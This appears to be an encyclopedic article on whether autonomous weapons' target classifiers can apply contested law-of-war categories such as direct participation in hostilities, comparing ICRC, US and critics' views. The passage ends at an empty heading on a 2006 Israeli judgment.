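# Combatant status and other contested legal categories as targets for machine classification in autonomous weapons

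## The legal categories and how an autonomous weapon recognises a target

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its central rules include distinction, which requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians who are directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. This rule is unusually hard to apply to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. A soldier aiming a rifle can consider whether the person in the sights is a combatant, whereas an autonomous weapon matches sensor data to a description of its target. Whoever activates the weapon has to trust that anything fitting the description will also be a lawful target. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW),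 a UN treaty on particular types of arms, while continuing to disagree about where several of the legal categories begin and end.

### Lawful targets and protected people

The main definitions are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction. Under article 43, combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and a few related groups, such as certain militias, and adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. The treaty does not define direct participation in hostilities, and the tests for it are disputed.

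Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat ("out of the fight"). These are people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Under article 52, an object is civilian unless it is a military objective, which means that it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and that its destruction, capture or neutralisation would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

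The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote IHL, holds that the core of these rules is also customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025 and later reissued with updates, sets out how the rules apply to autonomous weapons.

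A person can be a lawful target because of status or conduct. A soldier's status is membership of the armed forces, which makes the soldier open to attack whether firing a gun or asleep in barracks, though some lawyers argue that an attacker who could safely capture the soldier must do so. A farmer who picks up a rifle and joins an ambush loses protection from attack because of that conduct, and regains it when the conduct stops.

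In a war between two states, whether someone may be attacked depends largely on their status, which uniforms make visible. An insurgent group has no uniform and no membership list that its enemy can check, so the attacker has to rely on conduct. Someone seen laying a mine is a lawful target while laying it. Under the ICRC's test, someone whose lasting role in the group is to fight has a "continuous combat function", counts as a member of the group and may be attacked at any time. Membership is a kind of status, but the evidence for it is almost entirely what the person has done. Maya Brehm's *Targeting People*, a 2019 policy note for the British campaign group Article 36, lists what lawyers have yet to settle: the meaning of direct participation, the criteria for a person's status, and how much evidence is needed to overcome the presumption that someone is a civilian.

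### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most governments and campaigners define autonomous weapons in roughly the same way. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and take the US Defense Department's wording as the model. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further operator input. A system still counts if an operator is watching and can override it. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it covers missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar emissions) and even landmines, some of them decades old. Lundgren and Wood think this is too broad for most purposes, since a landmine and an armed drone with a trained vision system raise different problems. The breadth is useful for explaining recognition, because the basic mechanism is simplest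 in a landmine.

Two related technologies fall outside the definition. When a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a heat-seeking missile at it, the missile steers itself, but the pilot chose the target. The ICRC calls this "locking on" and does not count it as autonomy in the relevant sense. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. The legal difference between such a system and an autonomous weapon matters a great deal for responsibility but less for recognition, because software that recommends a person for attack also has to match data against a description of whom the law allows its users to kill.

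On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted its own definition, in a text that nearly 130 countries agreed to, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The definition describes weapons and technological components that operate together and can, without a human operator intervening, identify, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life". An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), specified that a system is not excluded from the definition merely because a human set the parameters of the target.

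In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points to a difficulty in the adopted wording. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Components that merely operate together could include a distant sensor and an analytical program whose output reaches a weapon, and the combination might change from one strike to the next. On that reading, autonomous weapons become hard to distinguish from decision support in a networked army, since the same program might send its output to a human analyst and later to a drone. The text is also not yet binding. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated, in the United Nations record of the meeting, that it reads the definition as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

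### From sensor reading to strike

A target profile is the description that triggers a strike. The ICRC's examples are the shape, speed, direction, or infrared or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. A landmine's profile is a weight, and the mine explodes when someone steps on the plate with enough pressure to exceed a set value. The designer wanted to target enemy soldiers, but the mine could measure only pressure, so pressure became the proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the category without defining it. A child or a returning farmer can also fit the profile.

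A weapon with a camera and a trained classifier goes through more steps, though the structure is the same. Suppose an operator launches a loitering munition (a drone that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target) set to attack troop carriers. The camera produces a grid of brightness values, which software reduces to features such as edges, proportions and the arrangement of wheels. Engineers chose these features by hand in older systems, but in machine learning they emerge from training. The classifier then turns the features into a score, say between 0 and 1, for how closely the reading resembles the troop carriers in its training data. The drone dives when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *x* is the sensor reading, *s*(*x*) is the score and *t* is a threshold someone set beforehand. The program never computes whether the attack is lawful. A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the vehicle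 is a troop carrier only if the classifier has been carefully calibrated, and even then it is not the probability that the vehicle is a military objective.

The training data are examples labelled with the answers that the developers treat as correct. A person looks at a picture and labels it "troop carrier" or "civilian truck", and the training procedure adjusts the classifier until its scores agree with the labels as often as possible. The developers then test the classifier by comparing its scores with the labels on examples they held back. The test result holds for vehicles and surroundings like those in the data, but a war can change what the same features indicate after training has ended.

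Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass under such a weapon during a test in which it does not fire, and 100 of them are troop carriers.

| | Troop carrier | Civilian truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above threshold | 90 | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| Score below threshold | 10 (false negatives) | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The classifier correctly marks 90 of the 100 troop carriers and wrongly marks 45 of the 900 civilian trucks. Its false positive rate is only 5%, but a third of the 135 vehicles it marks are civilian. If raising the threshold cuts the false positives to 9 and the correct matches to 70, about one marked vehicle in nine is civilian, but the weapon misses 30 troop carriers instead of 10. The two errors are far from equal in law, because a false negative spares a lawful target, while a false positive can destroy a protected object and kill the people in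 it. No mathematical rule determines the right balance between them, so whoever sets the threshold makes that choice.

The table also assumes that somebody knows which column each vehicle belongs in. That is reasonable for troop carriers, because two competent annotators with a clear photograph will nearly always agree. That agreement would disappear if the column were headed "civilian directly participating in hostilities", because annotators who follow different governments' readings of the law would put the same person in different columns. The number of false positives would then depend on whose reading the tester had adopted.

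### Two questions about any category

A machine can apply a legal category only if someone can write it down, in rules or labelled examples, in a form that people applying the law would accept, and a sensor can observe the facts the definition depends on. A category may meet only one of these conditions. For example, international lawyers might agree that a person who intends to surrender and clearly shows it is protected, but a camera image might not be enough to distinguish that gesture from another.

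The ICRC argues that where people are the targets, assessments of status, conduct, intent and causality cannot be reduced to numerical values for a target profile. One of its examples is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same images whatever the thief's motive, but the motive determines whether the thief may lawfully be targeted. A thief who wants to sell the weapons for personal gain is not directly participating in hostilities and remains protected. If the aim is to help the enemy, the theft is direct participation, and the thief is a lawful target for as long as it lasts.

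That example is strong evidence on the second question but weaker evidence on the first. The rule about the thief is fairly easy to write down, but no sensor reading reveals his motive. A human guard has the same trouble, as the ICRC partly concedes when it calls such determinations already complex for people. But the guard can shout, wait, look for an accomplice or ask a colleague who knows the man, and so gather information that a fixed profile does not include.

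A classifier can learn to recognise cats without a definition of a cat in terms of pixels, but it still needs labelled examples. People can label cats because they agree on which animals are cats and can see the answer in the picture. They often disagree about what counts as direct participation in hostilities, and often can't tell from an image whether someone is doing it. A program trained on their labels would learn to reproduce their guesses, including any proxies they relied on, such as whether a person is carrying a rifle. Shepherds and shopkeepers also carry rifles in many of the places where wars are fought. In a note for Article 36, Brehm argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person handling it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

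The legal category of a target can also change over time, and this affects objects as well as people. The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger it, or exactly when and where. In the ICRC's view, each strike is an attack that begins at activation, so the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and period. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but on any view someone has to rely on the target's category staying the same between the judgement and the explosion. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus changes from a military objective to a civilian object while its shape, speed and heat stay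 the same.

### What autonomous weapons attack today

Militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against targets for which both questions are fairly easy to answer. According to the ICRC's position paper, the typical targets are only incoming missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. The law treats these as military objectives by nature. An incoming missile does not revert to civilian use, and radar measures its speed and path well. Most of the weapons operate where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the exception, and the harm they did to civilians led states to write special treaties about them.

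This picture is probably broadly right, but the ICRC gives no count of systems, and its source on the supervision of defensive guns is a working paper from 2015. Supervision can also be limited in practice. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) notes that the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, both built to shoot down incoming projectiles, may allow for human control, but that people are far less able to monitor and react than the machine is. When users keep a firing zone empty of civilians, they make distinction unnecessary for the moment, so the empty zone doesn't show that the weapon can tell civilians from lawful targets. Brehm worries that such zones shift the burden of proof, so that a person who strays into one has to prove they are a civilian, when the attacker should have to establish that they are not.

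Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim, made public on 10 June, that drones tested by Ukrainian forces near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 killed Russian soldiers without human oversight after switching to "Terminator mode". The journal treats the claim as unconfirmed. If the claim is true, the drones targeted people, the class for which the ICRC considers a reliable profile hardly possible.

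The other case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to a *New York Times* investigation reported in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). According to the Norwegian outlet Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone hit a wall while heading for the station, and its wreckage killed the three. Ukrainian investigators who examined the remains of this and other drones believe that software chose the final target. Kun.uz's *Toʻliq sunʼiy intellekt boshqaruvidagi Rossiya droni Ukrainada 3 nafar tinch aholini oʻldirgan* (2026) gives their reasons: the drones had a camera but no antenna for a link to an operator, none of the roughly six in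 the group sent radio signals back to base, and they carried small Nvidia computers able to run image recognition.

The missing antenna is good evidence that no pilot was steering the drone at the end. But it does not show on its own whether the drone selected the petrol station itself or locked on to a picture of it that someone had loaded before launch. Under the ICRC's definition, the drone would be an autonomous weapon only if it selected the target itself. The investigators also belong to one side in the war. Still, a petrol station is not a military objective by nature. It can become one only through its location, purpose or use, for instance by fuelling army vehicles, and a picture of the station does not show who will be using it when the drone arrives.

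## The Red Cross criteria for direct participation in hostilities

The treaties do not define direct participation in hostilities, so lawyers worked from examples for decades. *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Schmitt, 2010) collects several. Under the British military manual of 2004, civilians who man an anti-aircraft gun are direct participants, but civilians who drive military transport vehicles are not. In 2008 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia listed carrying weapons close to combat as direct participation, and carrying arms and munitions in general as indirect. For machine learning, these examples would make a small labelled dataset with inconsistent labels, since a civilian driving shells up to the front would be a direct participant under the tribunal's list but not under the British manual.

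In 2003 the ICRC and the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, began looking for a better way to define direct participation than by example. By 2008 they had held five informal meetings in The Hague and Geneva, each with 40 to 50 legal experts from universities, armed forces, governments and non-governmental organisations, who attended in a private capacity. Schmitt, who took part, recounts that the experts first considered individual acts. They quickly agreed that sabotaging lines of communication was direct participation and that working in a canteen or a munitions factory was not. They disagreed about a civilian driving an ammunition truck in a combat zone. All regarded the truck as a lawful target. Some thought the enemy could also attack the driver, even away from the truck, while others thought he kept full civilian protection, so anyone attacking the truck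 had to weigh his likely death against the military gain.

The argument over the driver showed that the group needed criteria. Some experts proposed using intent to harm the enemy, but others objected that intent might be hard to discern in combat. Long-range weapons had made distance from the front line a poor guide to who was fighting, though it would have been much easier to measure. The group also dropped the degree of military command over the civilian as a criterion. More experts supported a test of how critical the act was to the violence itself, though it did not satisfy everyone. Under that test, preparing an aircraft for a particular mission would be direct participation, but scheduled maintenance at a depot would not.

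The ICRC published the result in 2009 as *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), which contains ten recommendations with a commentary. Melzer, the ICRC legal adviser who had run the process since 2004, presented the text as the ICRC's own reading of existing law. It is not binding and does not necessarily reflect what most of the experts thought. Some of them disagreed with parts of the text and asked the ICRC to remove their names so that they would not appear to endorse it. The ICRC thanked the experts in the published version without naming any.

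### Three tests for an act

Under the Guidance, direct participation depends on a person's specific acts and cannot be determined from affiliation or past record alone. An act qualifies only if it meets all three of the Guidance's criteria.

To meet the *threshold of harm*, an act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects from direct attack. The harm doesn't have to happen, and military harm can be slight and involve no bloodshed. Melzer's examples include clearing the enemy's mines, wiretapping its high command and guarding captured soldiers so that their comrades cannot free them. The experts discussed a woman who repeatedly peeked into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the attackers where they were. Sniping at civilians meets the threshold even if it has no military effect. Refusing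 to act as an informer never meets it, and cutting off a town's water does so only if it is likely to harm the military.

*Direct causation* separates the fighting from the war effort behind it. The act must cause the harm "in one causal step" or be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that causes it directly. The second option covers operations such as a drone strike, where one person flies the aircraft, another marks the target and another relays orders, and only a few of them do anything that would cause harm on its own. Whether an act is indispensable does not determine whether it is direct. People who produce an army's food and ammunition cause harm only indirectly, even though the army cannot fight without them, whereas one of several lookouts at an ambush participates directly even if the ambush would have worked without him. Closeness to the harm in time or space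 is only an indication of direct causation. Someone who lays a mine causes the harm directly however long it takes to explode, but someone who cooks for soldiers at the front does not cause harm directly.

Melzer uses this criterion to distinguish between two ammunition drivers. A civilian who delivers ammunition to an active firing position at the front line almost certainly participates directly in hostilities, while one who drives it from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the conflict zone, does not. The enemy may attack either truck, but it may not target the factory driver himself and must count his probable death as civilian harm. Much of the supply chain falls between these two cases, and Melzer gives no example of a delivery from a storehouse to a depot just behind the front.

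*Belligerent nexus* requires that the act be "specifically designed" to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. A shoot-out between police and bank robbers in a war zone does not meet this test, and neither does a civilian's use of force to stop marauding soldiers from committing rape. Refugees who clog a road can delay an army as much as a deliberate blockade would, but only people who block the road to help one side are participating directly.

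Melzer argues that nexus depends on the objective purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind. Almost all the experts agreed that nobody can reliably determine a civilian's motives during military operations. So a child who fights may still lose protection, as may a person whom an armed group has forced to fight. State of mind matters only in extreme cases, such as when a driver does not know that his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb.

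### When protection ends and returns

The enemy may attack a civilian whose act passes all three tests, but only while the act lasts. Under the Guidance, the act includes preparation for a specific operation and the journey there and back. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for a raid counts even if the raid is a day away and the crew will choose the target in flight, but buying, smuggling or hiding weapons for unspecified future use does not. The journey out begins when the person sets off for the operation. The return ends when the person has separated from the operation, for example by hiding the rifle and going back to other work. The civilian then regains full protection until the next hostile act, which lawyers call the "revolving door".

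Fighting members of an organised armed group stop being civilians for as long as they have a continuous combat function, which Melzer defines as a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of direct participation. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can have this function before firing a shot. The group's recruiters, trainers, financiers, propagandists and weapons smugglers do not have it unless they also take a direct part in hostilities. Uniforms, signs or certain weapons may reveal the function. Otherwise the attacker has to infer it from conduct, such as repeated participation in circumstances that point to a lasting role. A fighter who leaves the group for good becomes a civilian again without having to announce it, since lasting physical distance from the group and a return to civilian life can be enough.

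### The critics of 2010

In 2010 the *NYU Journal of International Law and Politics* published four critiques by lawyers who had taken part in the project: Schmitt, Kenneth Watkin, Bill Boothby and W. Hays Parks. Melzer replied in the same journal. In the Guidance, he had already given the ICRC's reasons on the main disputed points, with footnotes on how the experts had disagreed.

Schmitt thinks the threshold of harm is sound but leaves out too much. A civilian can affect the fighting by strengthening one side or weakening the other, but only weakening counts. Melzer argued in the Guidance that much of what a population does in wartime, such as growing food and supplying electricity, strengthens its own side, so a rule that counted all such acts would strip large parts of the population of protection. That is a good argument for having a limit, but it doesn't show that the limit must fall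 exactly between harm and benefit, because in battle helping one side often harms the other.

The dispute is sharper over bomb-makers. Melzer classes buying the parts for an improvised bomb, and assembling and storing it in a workshop, as indirect participation, and planting and detonating it as direct participation. Critics argue that an insurgent bomb-maker is much closer to the fighting than a worker in an arms factory. Schmitt had suggested that the best approach might be to ask how critical an act is to the violence. By that test, someone building a device for an attack would resemble the ground crew preparing an aircraft for its mission. Melzer answers that an unbroken chain of events from workshop to explosion is not enough, because the same chain also runs back to whoever smuggled the components. But he records that the experts remained divided on whether building such bombs could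 amount to preparing a concrete operation. Under his own rule on preparation, it seems to when the bomb is built for a specific attack, but not when it is built for general stock.

Watkin, a Canadian military lawyer, objected that the continuous combat function test treats the two sides unequally. An enemy may attack a cook in a state's army at any time, because the cook is a soldier, but a person who cooks full time for insurgents is a protected civilian. Schmitt also rejected the test, and his *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) criticizes the ICRC's text more broadly. Krebsbach's *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) objects that the criteria cover little beyond what a state's combat troops do. The United States applies broader rules of its own.

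Melzer had compared the insurgents' support staff with the private contractors who accompany a state's army, who are usually civilians too. He had also argued that membership cannot depend on abstract affiliation or family ties, because these criteria are prone to error and abuse when a group is secretive and keeps no formal membership list. The comparison with contractors resolves only part of Watkin's complaint, since the army's uniformed cook remains a target and the insurgents' cook does not. The argument about error is stronger and applies directly to machine classification, because a person's relatives and contacts are easier to store in a database than their function in a group.

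Boothby (2010), a British air force lawyer, examined the time limits of direct participation, including preparation, deployment and return. He objected that the revolving door lets a civilian who attacks repeatedly regain protection between attacks. In the Guidance, Melzer called the revolving door an integral part of the law and "not a malfunction", because it prevents attacks on people who pose no military threat at the time. He argued that even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next, and that soldiers cannot reliably establish who has a record of attacks and intends to continue.

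This is a claim about prediction, and it is in tension with continuous combat function, where repeated participation is evidence of a lasting role. Two men may each have planted five bombs, one for an organised group and the other on his own. The enemy may attack the first man even in his sleep, but the second only during each operation. This difference depends on their relationship to the group, and their bombings may look identical.

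Parks had influenced the debate on direct participation since his early legal advice, as the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities* recounts. He objected to the ninth recommendation, which limits force even against people who have lost their protection to what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. In the title of his critique, he accused the ICRC of lacking the mandate and expertise for this and of getting the law wrong. The legal objection is that states have already balanced military necessity against humanity in each rule of IHL, so applying the two principles on top of the rules upsets the balance they agreed.

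Melzer reasoned that a lack of protection is not the same as a right to kill without further consideration. He gives the example of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who phones targeting information to an attacking air force. The civilian is probably participating directly in hostilities, but if the opposing army firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to make an arrest at no extra risk. Some experts held that the law permits lethal force only where capture is impossible, and others that it contains no duty to capture. But nobody in either camp argued that soldiers must take greater risks to spare such a person, or that they may kill when there is manifestly no military need. The two camps therefore differed less in practice than Parks's title suggests. In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, Goodman (2013) later went further and argued that states did agree on important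 restraints on deadly force in the 1977 protocol.

### The criteria as a machine specification

An engineer could write the rule for civilians in one line. A civilian *c* is open to attack at time *t* only if some act *a* by *c* satisfies

*H*(*a*) and *D*(*a*) and *N*(*a*), with start(*a*) ≤ *t* ≤ end(*a*),

where *H* is the threshold of harm, *D* is direct causation and *N* is belligerent nexus. Members of armed groups need a separate test, *F*(*c*, *t*), which is true while the person has a continuous combat function. The logic is trivial for a computer. The difficulty is in finding the value of each term.

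| Term | What a sensor might show | What takes time or other sources | Role of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm, *H* | Someone fires a weapon or cuts a cable | Whether an army uses the cable | Small |
| Direct causation, *D* | A truck drives towards a gun position | Where the load goes, and for which operation | Considerable, because the plan of the operation matters |
| Belligerent nexus, *N* | Very little | Who planned the act and which side it was meant to help | Decisive |
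| Start and end | Someone sets out or puts down a rifle | Whether the journey is part of an operation | Considerable |
| Continuous combat function, *F* | A uniform, a sign or certain weapons | Repeated acts, ties to the group, whether the person has left | Considerable |

The threshold of harm is the criterion closest to something a classifier could learn. Footage of a person firing a rocket at soldiers contains most of what *H* requires. In other cases footage shows much less. A camera would show the woman at the building only looking through a doorway. *H*(*a*) is true when the probability of harm, given the act and the circumstances, is high enough, but Melzer says only that the harm must be one that "may reasonably be expected". Lawyers can leave that phrase to a commander's judgement, but an engineer would need a numerical threshold, and no treaty or court has supplied one.

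Whether an act meets the direct causation criterion depends on what it leads to. Tracking could distinguish the ammunition drivers, since one drives to a gun position and the other to a port. But an attacker who wants to stop the delivery must strike before the truck arrives, when its destination can only be predicted. The bomb-maker is harder to classify because a camera inside the workshop would record the same wires and explosives whether the device was for a planned ambush or for storage, so the program would need information about the plan.

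The start and end of participation are physical events, and a drone could record someone hiding a rifle and walking back to a field. To classify this as the end of participation, the system would need to have tracked the person continuously and ruled out that the walk was the first stage of another attack. Identifying a continuous combat function requires a longer record. Melzer notes the experts' point that soldiers reacting to an attack often have too little intelligence to identify members of a group, and so would generally have to limit their response to the duration of the hostile act. Striking a person at another time requires solid intelligence about that person's function. A weapon with only a camera and a classifier lacks that intelligence unless someone loads it beforehand, in which case the weapon is recognising an individual whom people have already classified.

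A camera cannot establish belligerent nexus, as the ICRC's example of the weapons thief illustrates. Taking weapons from a base reduces the army's capacity in one causal step, so *H* and *D* are true whatever the motive. *N* is true only if the thief acts to help the enemy and not for private gain. Melzer had already given the private case in the Guidance, where stealing military equipment for private use may cause enough harm but lacks the nexus.

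Let *p* be the base rate, which here is the share of such thieves who act for the enemy, and let *x* be the camera's reading. By Bayes' rule,

P(enemy | *x*) = *p* · P(*x* | enemy) / [*p* · P(*x* | enemy) + (1 − *p*) · P(*x* | private)].

If the two kinds of thief look alike to the camera, P(*x* | enemy) equals P(*x* | private), so the terms cancel and the answer is *p*. If one thief in five acts for the enemy, a weapon that attacked every thief it detected would be wrong about direct participation four times in five. A sharper camera or more training on thefts would not change this. The weapon would need a different kind of data to do better, such as an intercepted order or the route the stolen weapons take afterwards. A sentry could still use force against a private thief in self-defence or as law enforcement, but under stricter rules than for attacking an enemy.

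Melzer's distinction between objective purpose and state of mind helps a little, because the attacker can rely on outward facts, such as an insurgent driver waiting at the fence. But "private use" describes what the thief intends to do with the weapons, and often nothing outward shows this before they change hands. The Guidance also does not settle the case of a thief who cares only about money and knows that the buyer is an insurgent. When the facts leave doubt, the presumption of protection applies, and camera footage of such thefts would nearly always leave doubt.

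For those who accept it, the restraint on force also requires someone to judge whether soldiers nearby could make an arrest at no extra risk, which is a separate task from recognising the target. Because a loitering munition cannot take prisoners, a person would have to make that judgement before the launch or while still able to call off the strike.

### Measuring directness in cyber operations

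In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026) look for a measurable property behind the direct causation criterion. They consider civilian hackers and assume that the harm and the nexus are present, so that only causation is in question. In their simplest case, a volunteer drafts an attack script with a language model's help, picks the target and launches the attack. In another, a hacker approves each step that an AI agent proposes. Both people cause the harm directly. The difficult case is a hacker who tells a team of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, starts them and walks away. Saito and colleagues report no documented use of such a system by civilian hackers in the war in Ukraine, but they consider the technical barrier low.

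Over the following hours or days, the agents choose the weak points, write the attack code and adapt to the defences. Saito and colleagues argue that this is not one causal step. A person who lays a mine also leaves the scene, but has already fixed the rule by which it will explode, whereas the hacker has fixed only a goal. They argue that the integral-part rule does not cover the hacker either, because it joins the acts of several people in a concrete operation. The hacker acts alone, and the details of the operation do not exist at launch. The hacker is therefore, like a weapons researcher, an indirect participant whom the enemy may not attack, despite having deliberately launched an attack on a military target.

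The property they propose is "goal-specification granularity", meaning how much of the operation the human fixed when setting up the system. It has five levels:

- **Level 1:** the human specifies the target, the method and each step.
- **Level 2:** the human specifies the target and the type of method.
- **Level 3:** the human specifies only the target.
- **Level 4:** the human specifies a scope, such as one military installation, and the system chooses targets within it.
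- **Level 5:** the human specifies only an objective.

In their view, the existing test works at levels 1 and 2, is contestable at levels 3 and 4, and fails at level 5.

This is a proposal, and Saito and colleagues do not test whether different people would assign the same instruction to the same level. Their main example suggests that people might disagree. They place the attack on the logistics provider at level 5, although the hacker has named the organisation, which sounds much like the scope in level 4. They acknowledge that any working version would need rules for borderline cases.

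An example in the Guidance also weakens half of Saito and colleagues' argument. Melzer counts loading bombs onto an aircraft as direct participation even if the crew will select the target only during the operation, so an operation can be concrete enough while its target is still open. The example does not affect the other half, the absence of any later human decision, because the aircraft has a crew and the team of agents does not. Saito and colleagues concede that their scale does not resolve that part of the problem.

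The scale shows that one component of a legal criterion can correspond to something observable, provided the observer can read the instructions. Cloud companies could log the level of each deployment, but Saito and colleagues point out that such hackers can run freely available software on their own computers, where no company keeps a log. A determined user could also split a broad goal into a series of requests that each look narrow. An enemy deciding whether to attack the hacker would seldom have the instructions. From outside, a person typing a level 1 command looks the same as a person typing a level 5 command. When the damage appears days later, the person may no longer be doing anything that would help decide whether participation has ended.

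## How the United States and Israel define who may be attacked

The United States and Israel have both fought long wars against armed groups whose members wear no uniform, and neither follows the ICRC's criteria in full. The US Department of Defense sets out its rules in the *DoD Law of War Manual* (2016), first issued in 2015 as legal guidance for its personnel. The department supports the customary principle that civilians who take part in hostilities lose their protection. But it does not regard the wording of the 1977 protocol on this point as customary law, and it has not accepted "significant parts" of the ICRC's Guidance. The manual cites Stephen Pomper, a State Department lawyer, who wrote in 2012 that people on the operational side had found the Guidance too rigid and complex, and inaccurate about what states do. The leading statement of Israeli law is a 2006 Supreme Court judgment,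 which predates the Guidance.

### Members of armed groups in the US manual

The US category of group members is wider than the ICRC's continuous combat function. American forces may attack anyone who is formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group, whatever the person is doing at the time, unless the person is hors de combat. The Defense Department reasons that members share the group's hostile intent and that the group can give any of them a combat role at any moment. A 2003 rules card for the 101st Airborne Division in Iraq applied the same logic to a state's army. It gave "Shoot to eliminate the threat" as the response to an unarmed enemy soldier who does nothing but stare.

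Sometimes there is direct evidence of membership, such as an oath, a rank, a uniform or the group's own lists. Because members usually hide their connection, the department also names circumstantial signs. These include entering safe houses or training camps closed to outsiders, travelling along the group's clandestine routes, and travelling with members in remote places. Frequently taking part in the fighting also counts, as does doing work for the group that a soldier would do in a regular army. Where a group does not clearly separate members from helpers, a person can become a functional member without joining.

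Several of these signs are much closer to sensor data than the ICRC's criteria are. A phone's location history could show visits to a safe house or journeys along a smuggling route. But the signs are proxies, and for those based on places, routes and company, the department's footnotes cite American court rulings on whether the government could keep holding prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The judges in those cases had documents and testimony to weigh. The department warns that the standards for detaining a civilian often differ significantly from those for attacking one. A stay at an al-Qaida guesthouse may be strong evidence about a prisoner whose journey a court has reconstructed, but it is much weaker evidence about a stranger whom a drone films entering the building, since relatives, traders and cleaners may go in too.

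Leaving a group is also harder under the US manual than under the Guidance, where lasting distance from the group and a return to civilian life can be enough. Under the manual, former members must clearly show the opposing forces that they have left the group. Formally renouncing the group or joining a reconciliation programme would help, and the passage of time counts if other signs support it. A program that followed this rule could classify someone as a member on circumstantial evidence, but to reverse that classification it would need stronger proof, which an aerial camera is unlikely to record.

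### Direct participation as a matter of weighing

The department does not define direct participation for civilians outside any group. At a minimum, participation includes acts whose nature and purpose are to cause actual harm to the enemy. It also includes acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an adversary's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. The word "sustain" covers some of the war effort that Melzer had tried to keep separate from the fighting. It also partly answers Schmitt's complaint that, under the Guidance, only harm to one side counts and not benefit to the other.

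An act must pass all three of the ICRC's tests. The US manual instead lists considerations that may be relevant: how much harm the act does, how near it is to the fighting, what its purpose is, how much it matters militarily, and whether armed forces traditionally do such work. This is the "totality of the circumstances" in the title of Krebsbach's article. The US rule resembles a weighted sum whose weights nobody has published. A machine-learning program could estimate such weights, but only from a large collection of past decisions that lawyers agreed were correct.

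A footnote in the manual cites a 1989 memorandum in which Parks suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a civilian may be open to attack if their work is worth more to the war than their service as a soldier would be. He gave the example of more than 900 civilians who worked on the American atomic bomb. Under the Guidance, however, weapons researchers are normally indirect participants. In the manual's own, more cautious examples, workers in a munitions factory far from the fighting keep their protection from attack.

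The department rejects the revolving door, so someone in "a pattern of taking a direct part" does not regain protection between attacks. Otherwise, it argues, a "farmer by day, guerilla by night" would have more protection than a soldier, whom the enemy may attack in bed. A civilian who has taken part once, and will not do so again, does regain protection, because killing that person would serve no military need. The department concedes that some cases fall between the isolated act and the pattern, and leaves them to case-by-case analysis. The US rule differs from Melzer's partly in that an observer must predict whether the person will attack again, as well as judge whether an operation is still going on.

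American troops may also use force in self-defence against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent, which is a separate test from direct participation in hostilities. Supplying ammunition close to the fighting is a common example of direct participation, but it is not necessarily a hostile act. Training a classifier on footage labelled "threat" would therefore not train it to recognise direct participants.

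### The Israeli judgment of 2006

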